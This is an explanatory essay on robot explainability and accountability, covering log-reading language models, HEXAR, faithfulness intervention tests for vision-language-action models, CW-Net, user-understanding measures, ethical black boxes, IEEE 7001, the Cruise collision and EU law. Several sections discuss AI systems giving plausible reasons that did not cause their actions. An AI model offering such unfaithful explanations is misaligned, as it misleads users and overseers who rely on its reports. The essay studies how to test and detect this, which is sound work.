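A robot that stays in one home can also remember what it has already explained. *Personalised explanations in long-term human-robot interactions* (2025) describes a system that records what each user knows and uses large language models to adjust the level of detail and refer back to ideas the user has met before. The researchers compared three designs in two settings, a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant. The one that worked as intended first generated an explanation and then personalised it, cutting detail only when the user already knew something related.

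In the pantry case, the robot could mention the can and the ice on Monday, and by Thursday say only "the can's gone again". This would follow Grice's maxim of quantity more closely than repeating the full explanation every day. But the robot's record of what it has said may not match what the user knows. If the kettle was boiling loudly on Monday, the user may not have heard about the ice, and on Thursday the robot will leave out the fact they still need.

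## Checking that the explanation is true and has been understood

The robot put the chance of finding a drink in the fridge at 0.1. If it explains its trip to the pantry by saying "The fridge is empty", most users will accept that, even though the robot never concluded it. A buyer or investigator therefore needs two separate tests of an explanation. The first is for faithfulness, or whether the explanation names what actually produced the behaviour. The second is for understanding, or whether the listener can now predict what the robot will do, or correct it when it is wrong.

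### Four answers about the pantry

An answer can pass both tests, fail both, or pass only one.

| What the robot says | Faithful? | Understood? |
|---|---|---|
| "The can's probably gone, and there's ice by the pantry." | yes | yes |
| "Target probability at location 1 is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.4." | yes | not by most users |
| "The fridge is empty." | no, it overstates the belief | well enough for today's trip |
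| "I've chosen the best drinks experience for you." | no | no |

"The fridge is empty" is the tempting one, because it is short and a user who believes it would choose the pantry too. The exaggeration starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose the household moves its bottles to a cellar, and fetching one takes 250 seconds. On a morning when the robot again puts the chance of a can at 0.1, trying the fridge first takes

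$$20 + 0.9 \times 250 = 245 \text{ seconds on average}$$

which is slightly quicker than going straight to the cellar, so the robot looks in the fridge. A user who has learned to expect "probably gone" can make sense of this. A user who has heard every morning that the fridge is empty will think the robot is broken.

A robot that missed the visitor's new can may report its belief faithfully and still be wrong about the fridge. An explanation can also be true without being the reason for what the robot did. Suppose the brother did drink the can, but the robot runs on a network that sends it to the pantry every morning whatever it sees. "Because your brother drank the can" is then true, but it isn't why the robot went there. Looking in the fridge would confirm the robot's story, so the check has to include how the robot made its choice.

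### Language models that read the robot's logs

Most robots keep logs, which are time-stamped lines that each part of the software writes as it runs. A language model can turn these into sentences. In one system (Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, 2024), a language model collects all of the robot's logs and answers users' questions from them. According to *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026), this system is presented as suitable for any robot that runs ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, but was tested only on navigation. REFLECT, another system, condenses the robot's plan, camera images and sound recordings into a summary of events. It then checks whether each step of the plan achieved its purpose, and gives the language model different instructions depending on whether a step failed.

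The kitchen robot's log might record that a person took something from the fridge at 7:42, that the chance of a drink was 0.1 at 8:10, and that the robot set off for the pantry a second later. A language model could easily write "I went to the pantry because your brother took the can." But the log lists events in order without showing which led to which, so the "because" comes from the model's general knowledge of kitchens. If the log also includes a chair near the fridge door, there are two plausible explanations. If the planner had logged its comparison of 65 seconds with 50, the model could report that. The faithfulness of such an explanation therefore depends a lot on what the engineers chose to log.

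A language model may have even less information to work from. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a network trained by reinforcement learning picks a car's manoeuvres, and a language model decides whether to explain them to the passenger. The language model receives the passenger's latest request, a short description of the manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings, such as the colour of the next traffic light. None of these inputs includes the network's reason for choosing the manoeuvre. If the car braked because of a shadow while approaching a red light, an explanation written from these inputs would probably mention the light.

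Love and colleagues designed HEXAR (Hierarchical Explainability Architecture for Robots) as an alternative to giving one language model everything. Each part of the robot has its own explainer, and a selector decides which of them should answer. They built it for a TIAGo robot that helps in a home.

| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| task planner | A language model reads the user's request, the plan, any errors and the status of each step. |
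| navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, after a filter has removed repetitive lines. |
| speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking. |
| asking people for help | A causal model works out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed. |
| recommending a pizza | A program called LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most. |

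If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector goes straight to the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer to suit the question. (LIME is an odd choice for the pizzas, since the recommender is a decision tree that a program could read directly, but Love and colleagues wanted to show that very different techniques can work side by side.)

The researchers tested HEXAR in 20 situations staged in a studio apartment, such as an obstacle in the robot's path, a charger that was still plugged in and a person who refused to help. Three versions of each instruction and three questions about each run gave 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that had the same information, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the results. Three of the researchers marked each explanation without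 knowing which method had produced it.

| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| named the real cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| named the cause and included nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| average time in seconds | 1.73 | 7.86 | 10.05 |

The merged version found the cause nearly as often as HEXAR but kept adding false details. When the robot couldn't drive because it was charging, the merged version gave that cause but also wrongly blamed the robot's plan. A user who believed both explanations would unplug the robot and then waste time on a plan that was fine. The single language model was competitive on navigation and planning but did much worse when the robot had been asking people for help.

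These results are good evidence that a language model makes fewer false statements when it is given information from only the relevant part of the robot. But HEXAR's selector suits a test with one known fault at a time, and the 180 explanations come from only 60 recordings, so they are not 180 independent tests. The selector chose wrongly once, when the planner had left out a trip to the living room. The robot then replied "I do not have enough information to answer this question", which was unhelpful but not false. No users heard the explanations, so the experiment tested their accuracy but not whether people would understand them.

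### Robots that write out their reasons first

A robot can write out its reasoning before it acts instead of explaining the action afterwards. For example, a driving model in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) receives an instruction to park near the silver SUV ahead and to give its reasoning about the camera image along with a decision. Such models usually generate the text first and then the movement, with both the image and the text available. The text can therefore influence the movement, but the model may also rely on the image alone.

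*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance when the robot writes it out, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. A supplier who reports that a robot performs better when it writes out its reasoning has shown only that the reasoning is functional.

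Engineers can check for faithfulness with an intervention test, in which they change the stated reason and see whether the action changes. Suppose the kitchen robot writes "The can is gone, so I'll go to the pantry." An engineer replaces this with "The can is in the fridge, so I'll go to the fridge", leaves the camera image as it was, and lets the robot continue. The engineer repeats this 100 times, because the robot may not always act the same way. If the robot went to the pantry in 97 of 100 runs with its own words and still does so in 95 of 100 with the new ones, the words made almost no difference. (These numbers are invented.)

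Foutter and colleagues define a strict version. The robot makes an observation $o$, writes its reasoning in stages $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ and then takes an action $a$. If someone overwrites stage $k$ with new words $r'$, a faithful robot should satisfy

$$\Pr(a \mid o, r_1, \ldots, r_{k-1}, do(r_k = r')) = \sum_{r_K} \Pr(r_K \mid r')\,\Pr(a \mid r_K)$$

The left side is how likely each action is after the change. The right side is how likely it should be if the new words shape the later stages and the last stage alone determines the action. The sum covers every possible output of the last stage. The observation is missing from the right side, so the robot can't use what it saw to choose the action. For example, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because a car must see the road to turn without hitting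 the kerb. In practice, it would be enough if the choice between turning and going straight followed the new words.

Testers can also change the scene without changing the words. In another example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the car writes that the next lane is clear and moves into it. If testers edit the tree out of the image, the car should go straight on. This test resembles replaying the request for a drink without the images of the brother.

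The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose a network steers around the tree because it detects it, and separately writes a sentence about the tree. Removing the tree would change both the steering and the sentence, so the car would pass that test. Overwriting the sentence would not change the steering, so the car would fail the other test. A passenger told "I changed lanes because of the tree" would still have heard the truth. The failure matters more to an engineer who wants to catch mistakes by reading the car's reasoning, because the sentence and the steering could disagree the next time something unusual happens.

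Foutter and colleagues found some signs of a gap between reasoning and predicted path in a family of driving models called Alpamayo. An annotator compared two versions on 200 samples, one trained on annotated demonstrations and the other given further reinforcement learning. The second version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was no better or had become worse. This suggests that the path doesn't depend closely on the reasoning, but they call the link inconclusive, and the comparison didn't involve changing the words of the reasoning to see whether the path changed too.

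They consider intervention tests impractical as a training goal, so they trained a critic called Pinocchio to look for inconsistencies instead. It compares the scene with the robot's description of it, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, and both the decision and the justification with the movement. A single mismatch makes the whole account inconsistent. A kitchen robot would fail if it wrote "go to the pantry" but drove to the fridge, or if it described an open fridge door when the door was shut.

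A driving model trained with the critic improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing way of matching reasoning to actions, and by 18% over training on path accuracy. It was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to rare, artificially edited scenes. This last result is the most interesting because it comes from changing the situation. As Foutter and colleagues point out, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a robot could give a consistent explanation and still act for some other reason.

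*GridDriver* (2026) describes a driving model that produces a path and an explanation together. It reports that changing the language influenced the path, although the reasoning was not always consistent. A buyer would therefore need test results for the particular model in the robot.

### A car that has to use its own explanation

Another way to get faithful explanations is to build the robot so that it can't act without them. Kenny, Tomov and Shah built CW-Net this way with colleagues at MIT and the driving company Motional, and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

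In an ordinary neural planner, the network turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene, and its last stage uses this summary to choose a path. CW-Net converts the summary into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which the last stage must use to choose a path. The driver sees these concepts on a display. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that its driving was within 1% of leading planners.

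Rudin objected that readable copies of a black box explain it wrongly wherever the two differ. CW-Net mostly avoids this problem because the modified planner drives the car, so its concepts help determine what the car does even when the original planner would have done something else.

In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Removing the cone was an intervention test, which the driver's explanation failed. To test the display's explanation, an engineer could hold the "stopped vehicle" concept at zero and see whether the car drove on. The case also shows that an explanation can be faithful even when the planner is mistaken, because the display correctly showed that the planner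 was acting as if there was a stopped vehicle.

In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver thought the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the "close to cyclist" concept stayed low. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner had no way to use that information. It was choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system stopped the car each time. The driver became more careful around the cyclist before anyone had worked out the full cause.

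The guarantee has limits. According to The Rundown, CW-Net classified some concepts wrongly in the researchers' validation tests. The car does use the number behind "approaching stopped vehicle", but a high number doesn't prove that there is a stopped vehicle on the road. The researchers also tested only a limited set of scenarios and one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, which they have to read while supervising a moving car.

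### Finding out what the listener has learned

The most direct test of understanding is a prediction task. After the explanation, the tester describes a new situation and asks the user what the robot will do. For example, someone puts a new can in the fridge while the robot is charging in another room. A user who has learned that the robot acts on what it has seen will expect it to go to the pantry, while one who has learned only that the fridge was empty will probably expect the robot to go to the fridge. The tester also needs a comparison group that heard no explanation, because people who guess between the two places will be right about half the time.

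Researchers used prediction tasks to test CW-Net on people who weren't in the car. According to The Rundown, nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts took part in one online study. Another, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts improved predictions in both studies, including during surprising events in the second. This is fairly strong evidence of understanding, especially because the comparison group in the second study also had information to look at. But people watching recordings at home can give the display all their attention. The studies also measured only prediction, so they don't establish that the display would prevent crashes.

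Questionnaires are easier to run, but they measure what people think they know or how they feel about the robot. This can differ a lot from what they have learned, as the online experiment with R5 showed.

Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they take over from the robot, how many mistakes they make and how long a task takes. In the kitchen, a tester could see whether the user shows the robot the new can or just repeats the order. The safety driver's extra caution around the cyclist was a sign of understanding, but only in a single case.

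A rise in trust is a good result only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a robot brings the right drink on seven mornings out of ten, and each morning the user can either check on the robot or leave it alone. The following numbers are invented.

| What the user hears | Leaves it alone when it is right (7 mornings) | Leaves it alone when it is wrong (3 mornings) | Good decisions out of 10 |
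|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| a smooth but empty explanation | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| an informative explanation | 6 | 0 | 9 |

The empty explanation produces the most trust, since the user leaves the robot alone every morning. The user is over-relying on the robot and no longer catches any of its mistakes, yet the number of good decisions rises from six to seven. With the informative explanation, the user relies on the robot slightly less often than with no explanation and makes the right choice far more often. To detect over-reliance, a tester has to include mornings when the robot is wrong and count them separately.

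Explanations don't always raise trust. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, a harder version with nine small boards inside a large one. Both robots used the same trained network. In two groups, one robot explained its moves while the other only announced them. In a third group, neither robot explained its moves. Each person watched three clips and bet on a winner after each.

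People rated the explaining robots as more human-like and lively, but not as more intelligent or competent. They didn't bet on them more often either. The red robot received 57 of 93 bets (61%) when neither robot gave explanations, and 53 of 99 (54%) when the red one explained its moves. The clips were short, so the viewers may have judged by the board. The explaining robot also said more, which could be why it seemed livelier.

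The explanations in this experiment came from a separate program, not the network. The program applied 12 hand-written rules to the board and the chosen move to find a sensible reason, such as "I have blocked my opponent here". The reason might fit the move perfectly and still have played no part in the network's choice. The participants never had to predict the robot's next move, so the bets and ratings tested how the explanations affected people's opinion of the robot, not whether the explanations were faithful or understood.

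### How much testing there has been

The review of social cues by Wallkötter and colleagues also tallied the findings of studies from 2009 to 2019 under three main measures. Trust covers whether people agree with the robot's decisions and feel confident about how it works, usually measured by questionnaire. Robustness is how well people and robots avoid failures, and efficiency is how quickly they finish a task. Some papers appear in more than one row.

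| Measure | Positive effect | No significant effect | Negative effect | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trust | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| robustness | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| efficiency | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

These results are encouraging for trust and robustness. The evidence for robustness is more convincing, because researchers often counted actual successes and failures, and most of the papers tested their results statistically. Eight of the 18 papers on trust had no statistical tests. Wallkötter and colleagues also treated people's own ratings of how well they could predict a robot as a measure of trust, so a positive result for trust doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's predictions improved. The results for efficiency are mixed, perhaps because listening to an explanation takes up the time it saves.

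The absence of negative results is a little suspicious. Explanations may do no harm, or researchers may be less likely to publish studies in which explanations did harm. The counts are also slightly incomplete, because the table omits another study, mentioned in the review's text, that showed no significant effect on robustness.

Many systems have no proposed test of their explanations. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, a systematic review by Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024), covers 22 papers published from 2018 to 2023, filtered from 803 initial search results. Only 11 proposed a way to evaluate the explanations. One of the other 11, partly the reviewers' own work, describes an early system in which a language model reads a robot's logs.

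Even this half is probably an overestimate. To be included, a paper had to score more than 7 out of 10 on a quality checklist, and one of the ten points was for having a method of evaluating explanations. Some of the proposed measures concern accuracy, but others are response time, word count or user satisfaction, and a robot could do well on all three of these with a false explanation.

Of the 22 systems, 18 ran only in simulation, three only in the real world and one in both. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that the pandemic and a lack of space and hardware may be partly responsible. Simulation is reasonable for testing faithfulness, because a researcher can replay the same scene with one thing changed, but it is less suited to testing understanding, because someone watching a screen isn't waiting for a drink or worrying about where the robot will turn. Of the four systems that ran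 in the real world, only Han and Yanco's, which replays what the robot did to help the user understand it, came with a proposed evaluation method.

### When a false account helps

Suppose the kitchen robot is controlled by a network that nobody can interpret, and a separate program generates plausible reasons for the robot's actions. The program outputs "your brother drank the can", the user stops wondering about the fridge, and the drink arrives. If nobody can find any link between that reason and the network's choice, it is doubtful whether the robot has explained its action.

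There is a reasonable case that it has. If people explain things for a listener, the obvious measure of success is what the listener gains, and this user gained peace of mind and a correct belief about the can. Gaszczyk argues that partly false explanations can produce real understanding. As Lipton pointed out, people may use different processes to make decisions and to explain them, and we still call the results explanations. Demanding complete faithfulness would rule out nearly every short answer, because a short answer leaves out most of what produced the behaviour.

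But leaving out causes is different from adding a false one. Van Fraassen required the reason to be relevant, and the brother's drink isn't relevant if the network would have sent the robot to the pantry anyway. The false cause can also mislead the user, who may put a new can in the fridge, show it to the robot and expect it to go there tomorrow. The robot will go to the pantry again. The explanation seemed to help only because nobody had tested the user's understanding beyond the first trip.

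The hardest case for this argument is a false account that gives good predictions. The brother drinks the can on school days, so if the robot said "I skip the fridge because it's a school day", the user could predict every trip until the first school day that the brother was ill, even if the calendar played no part in the robot's decisions. Until then, the user might learn more from this account than from a faithful description of the camera images.

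On balance, the objection is stronger. A simplified account can explain a robot's behaviour if it names a real cause and doesn't mislead the listener in situations they are likely to meet. "The fridge is empty" is a borderline case, because it points to the right belief but exaggerates it. An account that substitutes another cause doesn't explain the behaviour, however much it helps the listener. The reasons in the tic-tac-toe experiment were justifications, because they showed why a move was sensible without showing why the network made it. The remark about school days is a forecast, and the robot could give it honestly by dropping the "because" and saying "I usually go to the pantry on school days."

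## Settling who is accountable for what the robot did

Suppose a care home's robot drops a bottle and a resident slips on the wet floor. The robot explains that it dropped the bottle because its gripper was wet, and an engineer confirms this from the logs. The resident understands the explanation, but someone still has to pay for the hospital stay and repair the gripper. To ensure this happens, a person or organisation has to be accountable for what the robot did.

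### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament or a journalist.

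Bovens split the definition into seven conditions. The table applies them to the robot that explained the dropped bottle, and to the supplier of a similar robot that can't explain anything.

| Condition | The robot that explains | The supplier of the silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| There is an actor and a forum. | The resident listens, but no court can summon the robot. | A court can hear the resident's claim. |
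| The actor has to answer. | Its software makes it answer. | The law or a contract requires it to. |
| It explains and justifies. | It explains, but justifies nothing. | An engineer explains the fault, and a manager defends selling the robot. |
| The account is about its conduct. | yes, the dropped bottle | yes, the design, testing and sale |
| The forum can ask questions. | yes | yes |
| The forum can pass judgement. | The resident can blame it. | The court can find the supplier at fault. |
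| The actor may face consequences. | no | yes, such as paying damages |

The last condition rules out the robot most clearly. The consequences Bovens lists include fines, disciplinary measures and a ruined reputation, and a robot has no money, job or reputation to lose. Retraining the robot or switching it off might also count as consequences, but when the owner switches it off, the loss falls on the owner.

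The supplier can meet every condition even if the robot never speaks. The supplier's engineer might have to admit that nobody knows why the neural network opened the gripper, but the court could still ask the company to justify selling a robot that nobody understood.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, consequences must be possible but don't have to follow. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself, since an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave the penalty to someone else. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum. A supplier that published every log on a website would be transparent, but it would not be accountable if nobody could question it about them.

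Some definitions in robotics blur these distinctions. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) defines explainability as an agent's ability to produce records of its decisions and understandable reasons for them. The records and the reasons often serve different people. An investigator can use a record long after an accident, but, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a pedestrian passing the robot will probably never see it. A supplier could also take the definition to mean that good records fulfil its obligations, when they only give a forum something to examine.

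In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes two common meanings of "accountability". As a virtue, it is a positive quality of an organisation or official. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company that advertises its "accountable robots" is probably using the first meaning. A care home's contract needs the second, so it should state who will answer, to whom, and what happens if the answer isn't good enough.

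### The ethical black box

A forum can't judge much without evidence. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot senses and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could discover how and why the robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with an "ethical governor", the part that handles ethical reasoning, and would have the recorder store the governor's internal states in the moments before an accident.

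Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft technical standard. They call the box "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one. The box is mainly for accident investigators, but designers and operators could use it to find faults, and the robot could use it to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" To answer, the robot would have to read the box, which breaks the design's rule that data flows only from the robot to the box so that the box can't affect the robot's behaviour.

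The draft specifies three kinds of record. One identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the number of records in the box and the dates they cover. The rest contain the robot's operating data, which can include motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, battery level, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

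The draft requires the name of a responsible person, which helps a forum find someone to question. But almost all the operating data is optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, so a box could apparently comply by recording little more than the time. The care home should therefore list the optional fields it needs, beginning with the decision code and reason.

The box also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. If it had room for 86,400 records and wrote one per second, it would keep 24 hours of records. If a resident complained two days after the fall, the evidence would be gone unless somebody had copied it. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. This kind of checksum is suited to detecting accidental damage but not tampering, because someone who edited a record could compute a new one.

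### Working recorders for ROS 2 robots

In 2023, a robotics group at the University of León in Spain built a proof of concept for robots that run ROS 2. The group developed the code, published as uleroboticsgroup's *nav2_accountability_explainability*, using a simulated robot driving through a hospital. One program records the robot's data for later replay. An operator can switch it on and off, or set it to start only when there is an obstacle or a step in the robot's behaviour tree fails. A second program answers questions. In the sample output, the robot meets an obstacle and changes its path. When someone asks why, it replies, "I have changed the planned path because there was an obstacle."

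That is a reasonable answer for a visitor waiting in the corridor. An investigator might also want to know what the obstacle was and whether the robot could have seen it sooner, and the recording would help answer those questions. But a recording that starts when the robot meets the obstacle could miss the seconds before, so continuous recording is safer if there is enough storage. The group calls the recorder its "accountability solution". In Bovens's terms, the recorder supplies evidence, and somebody still has to answer for what that evidence shows.

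The company that has to answer for an accident may also control the logs. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (2024), Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues from the same university addressed this by storing proofs of the log's integrity on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is extremely hard to alter. The usual form of proof is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. If a supplier later changed the kitchen robot's estimate from 0.1 to 0.6 in the log, the log's hash would no longer match the one on the blockchain.

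A language model then writes explanations from the protected logs. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues tested the system in three navigation scenarios, using both people and language models as judges. They report that the explanations were accurate and that the system had little effect on the robot's performance. But the blockchain protects only what the robot originally wrote, including any wrong sensor readings, and it can't ensure that the language model's explanations are faithful.

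Developers still disagree about how much a robot should record. In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a 2026 discussion on a robotics forum, one developer complains that standard logs show what a robot did but rarely why. The developer imagines a safety officer who arrives after a robot has hit a pedestrian and asks which version of the safety rules was running, which rule the robot applied, and how to verify that neither record has been edited since. Another developer replies that tools for tracing requirements already exist, and that a log file and a spreadsheet might pass an audit. Both agree that engineers can reconstruct each accident by hand in aviation, as they do now, because crashes are rare, but that this method won't work for large numbers of robots.

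### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The draft IEEE standard that counts explainability as part of transparency became IEEE 7001-2021. According to Winfield and colleagues, the draft graded transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level sets a requirement that an assessor can check.

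For users, level 3 requires a "why did you just do that?" function. When the user activates it, the robot must explain its previous action in speech or on-screen text. The pantry robot could meet this level by saying that the can was probably gone.

For accident investigators, level 4 requires the robot to log its sensor inputs, users' commands and the outputs to its motors, with dates and times. The log must follow an existing open or industry standard and include the robot's high-level decisions and the reasons for them. The pantry robot's log would need to contain the request, the camera data, the choice of the pantry, and the comparison of 65 seconds with 50 that determined this choice.

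The levels build on each other for investigators but not for users, so a robot could have the "why" function without the user manual that level 1 requires. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with only a manual would comply, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a product "complies". A buyer should ask which level the product reaches for each group.

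The standard's examples for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concern whether the supplier has certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, a process for ethical governance and complete audit trails. This part of the standard is the closest to accountability, because a court needs more than the robot's log to judge whether a supplier acted responsibly.

Zhu and colleagues criticise the standard for covering only data privacy for the public and neglecting how a robot should communicate with passers-by. This seems slightly unfair, because the draft's first level for the public requires a robot to identify itself as an autonomous system. However, meeting that requirement would not tell a visitor in the hallway which way the robot is about to turn.

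### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived. The best account of what Cruise did next is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

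Cruise had good records of the collision. A 45-second video showed the car hitting the woman, moving forward again and dragging her. By the next morning the company's leaders had discussed the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about it.

Engineers had to work out why the car moved after the collision. According to Fortune (2024), the car stopped after detecting the woman but wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision, so it began to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the mistake to three errors, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

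If the car had been able to generate an explanation, it might have been "Something hit my side, so I pulled over." This would have been faithful to the car's processing but false as a description of the accident, and it would have omitted the woman under the car. An investigator would still have needed to watch the video and question the engineers.

Cruise failed to point out the dragging when its staff met city, state and federal officials on 3 October. The staff intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and Cruise assumed that officials would ask questions if they wanted to know more. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or completely. Under Bovens's definition, the actor has to inform the forum first, since officials who don't know about the dragging can't ask about it.

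Cruise's leaders were also preoccupied with correcting media reports that their car had caused the accident. The Nissan had hit the woman first, which explained why she was in the Cruise car's path but not why the car had dragged her, and the regulators most needed to ask about the dragging. The media saw a video that stopped before the Cruise car hit her.

The evidence suggests that Cruise told at least some agencies about the dragging. The federal road safety agency received the full video within hours, and Cruise employees say they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. However, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in the state.

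Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions entirely. Cruise had a better record of its car's actions in the street than of its staff's meeting with the DMV, and the firm couldn't establish for certain which video the staff had shown there.

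Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that after the accident Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident, and agreed to pay a fine of $500,000. Cruise had to answer to several forums even though the car itself produced no explanation, and the harshest judgements concerned what people at the company had failed to say.

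### What European law requires

The two EU laws that matter most for robots are the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive decisions, such as hiring or access to public benefits, and AI that performs safety functions in some regulated products. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the first kind and August 2027 for the second, but the EU postponed both.

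| Provision | What it requires | Which property | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. | transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must log events automatically. | transparency | 2 December 2027 for sensitive decisions, 2 August 2028 for products |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output. | transparency and some interpretability | the same dates |
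| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision must explain it to the person affected. | part of accountability | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Machinery Regulation, on communication | Some machines that learn must tell operators what they are going to do and why. | explainability | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, on records | Some machines that learn must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, for the authorities. | transparency | 20 January 2027 |

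As of December 2026, the maker of a household robot mainly has to make sure people know the robot uses AI. The pantry robot probably isn't high-risk, and nothing in the AI Act requires it to explain why it skipped the fridge.

Article 86, often called a right to explanation, covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a public authority uses a care robot's assessment to refuse a resident a service, the authority must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The robot itself does not have to provide the explanation. The right may be hard to use before December 2027 because it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk.

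The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring explainability. It requires a machine designed to operate with some autonomy and change its own behaviour to communicate, where relevant, "what it is going to do and why" in a way operators can understand. This presumably excludes robots running on a fixed pantry rule, as well as explanations to bystanders, since the duty is towards operators. The older Machinery Directive, which lacks this requirement, applies until 20 January 2027.

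A care home should check the amended texts before it cites any of these dates in a contract. Lawmakers also negotiated over whether machinery should follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly or through the Machinery Regulation. The outcome affects which law a robot's maker has to satisfy.

### Can a talking robot take the blame for its maker?

A robot that explains itself could make it easier for its maker to avoid blame. When the robot says "I dropped the bottle because my gripper was wet", it sounds as if the robot is at fault. The explanation also mentions only the gripper. If the company knew about the problem and decided against a more expensive grip sensor, the explanation leaves that out. The resident already has an answer and may not think to ask the company.

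The robot's maker also writes the software that chooses the explanation. Any accident has many causes, so the software can give a true answer that names whichever one suits the company. "You handed me a wet bottle" might be as accurate as "my gripper can't hold wet bottles", and both would pass a test of faithfulness, but the first blames the resident.

The reply is that explaining an act doesn't transfer the duty to answer for it. An employee who explains a mistake to a customer doesn't release the employer from liability, and a robot can't bear liability under present law. A good explanation may even make it easier to hold the maker to account, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that explanations after an accident could help regulators and courts do this. If the robot had said nothing, the company could have blamed the resident's unsteady walking, and the resident would have had little to reply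 with. Cruise directed attention to the Nissan driver without any explanation from its car.

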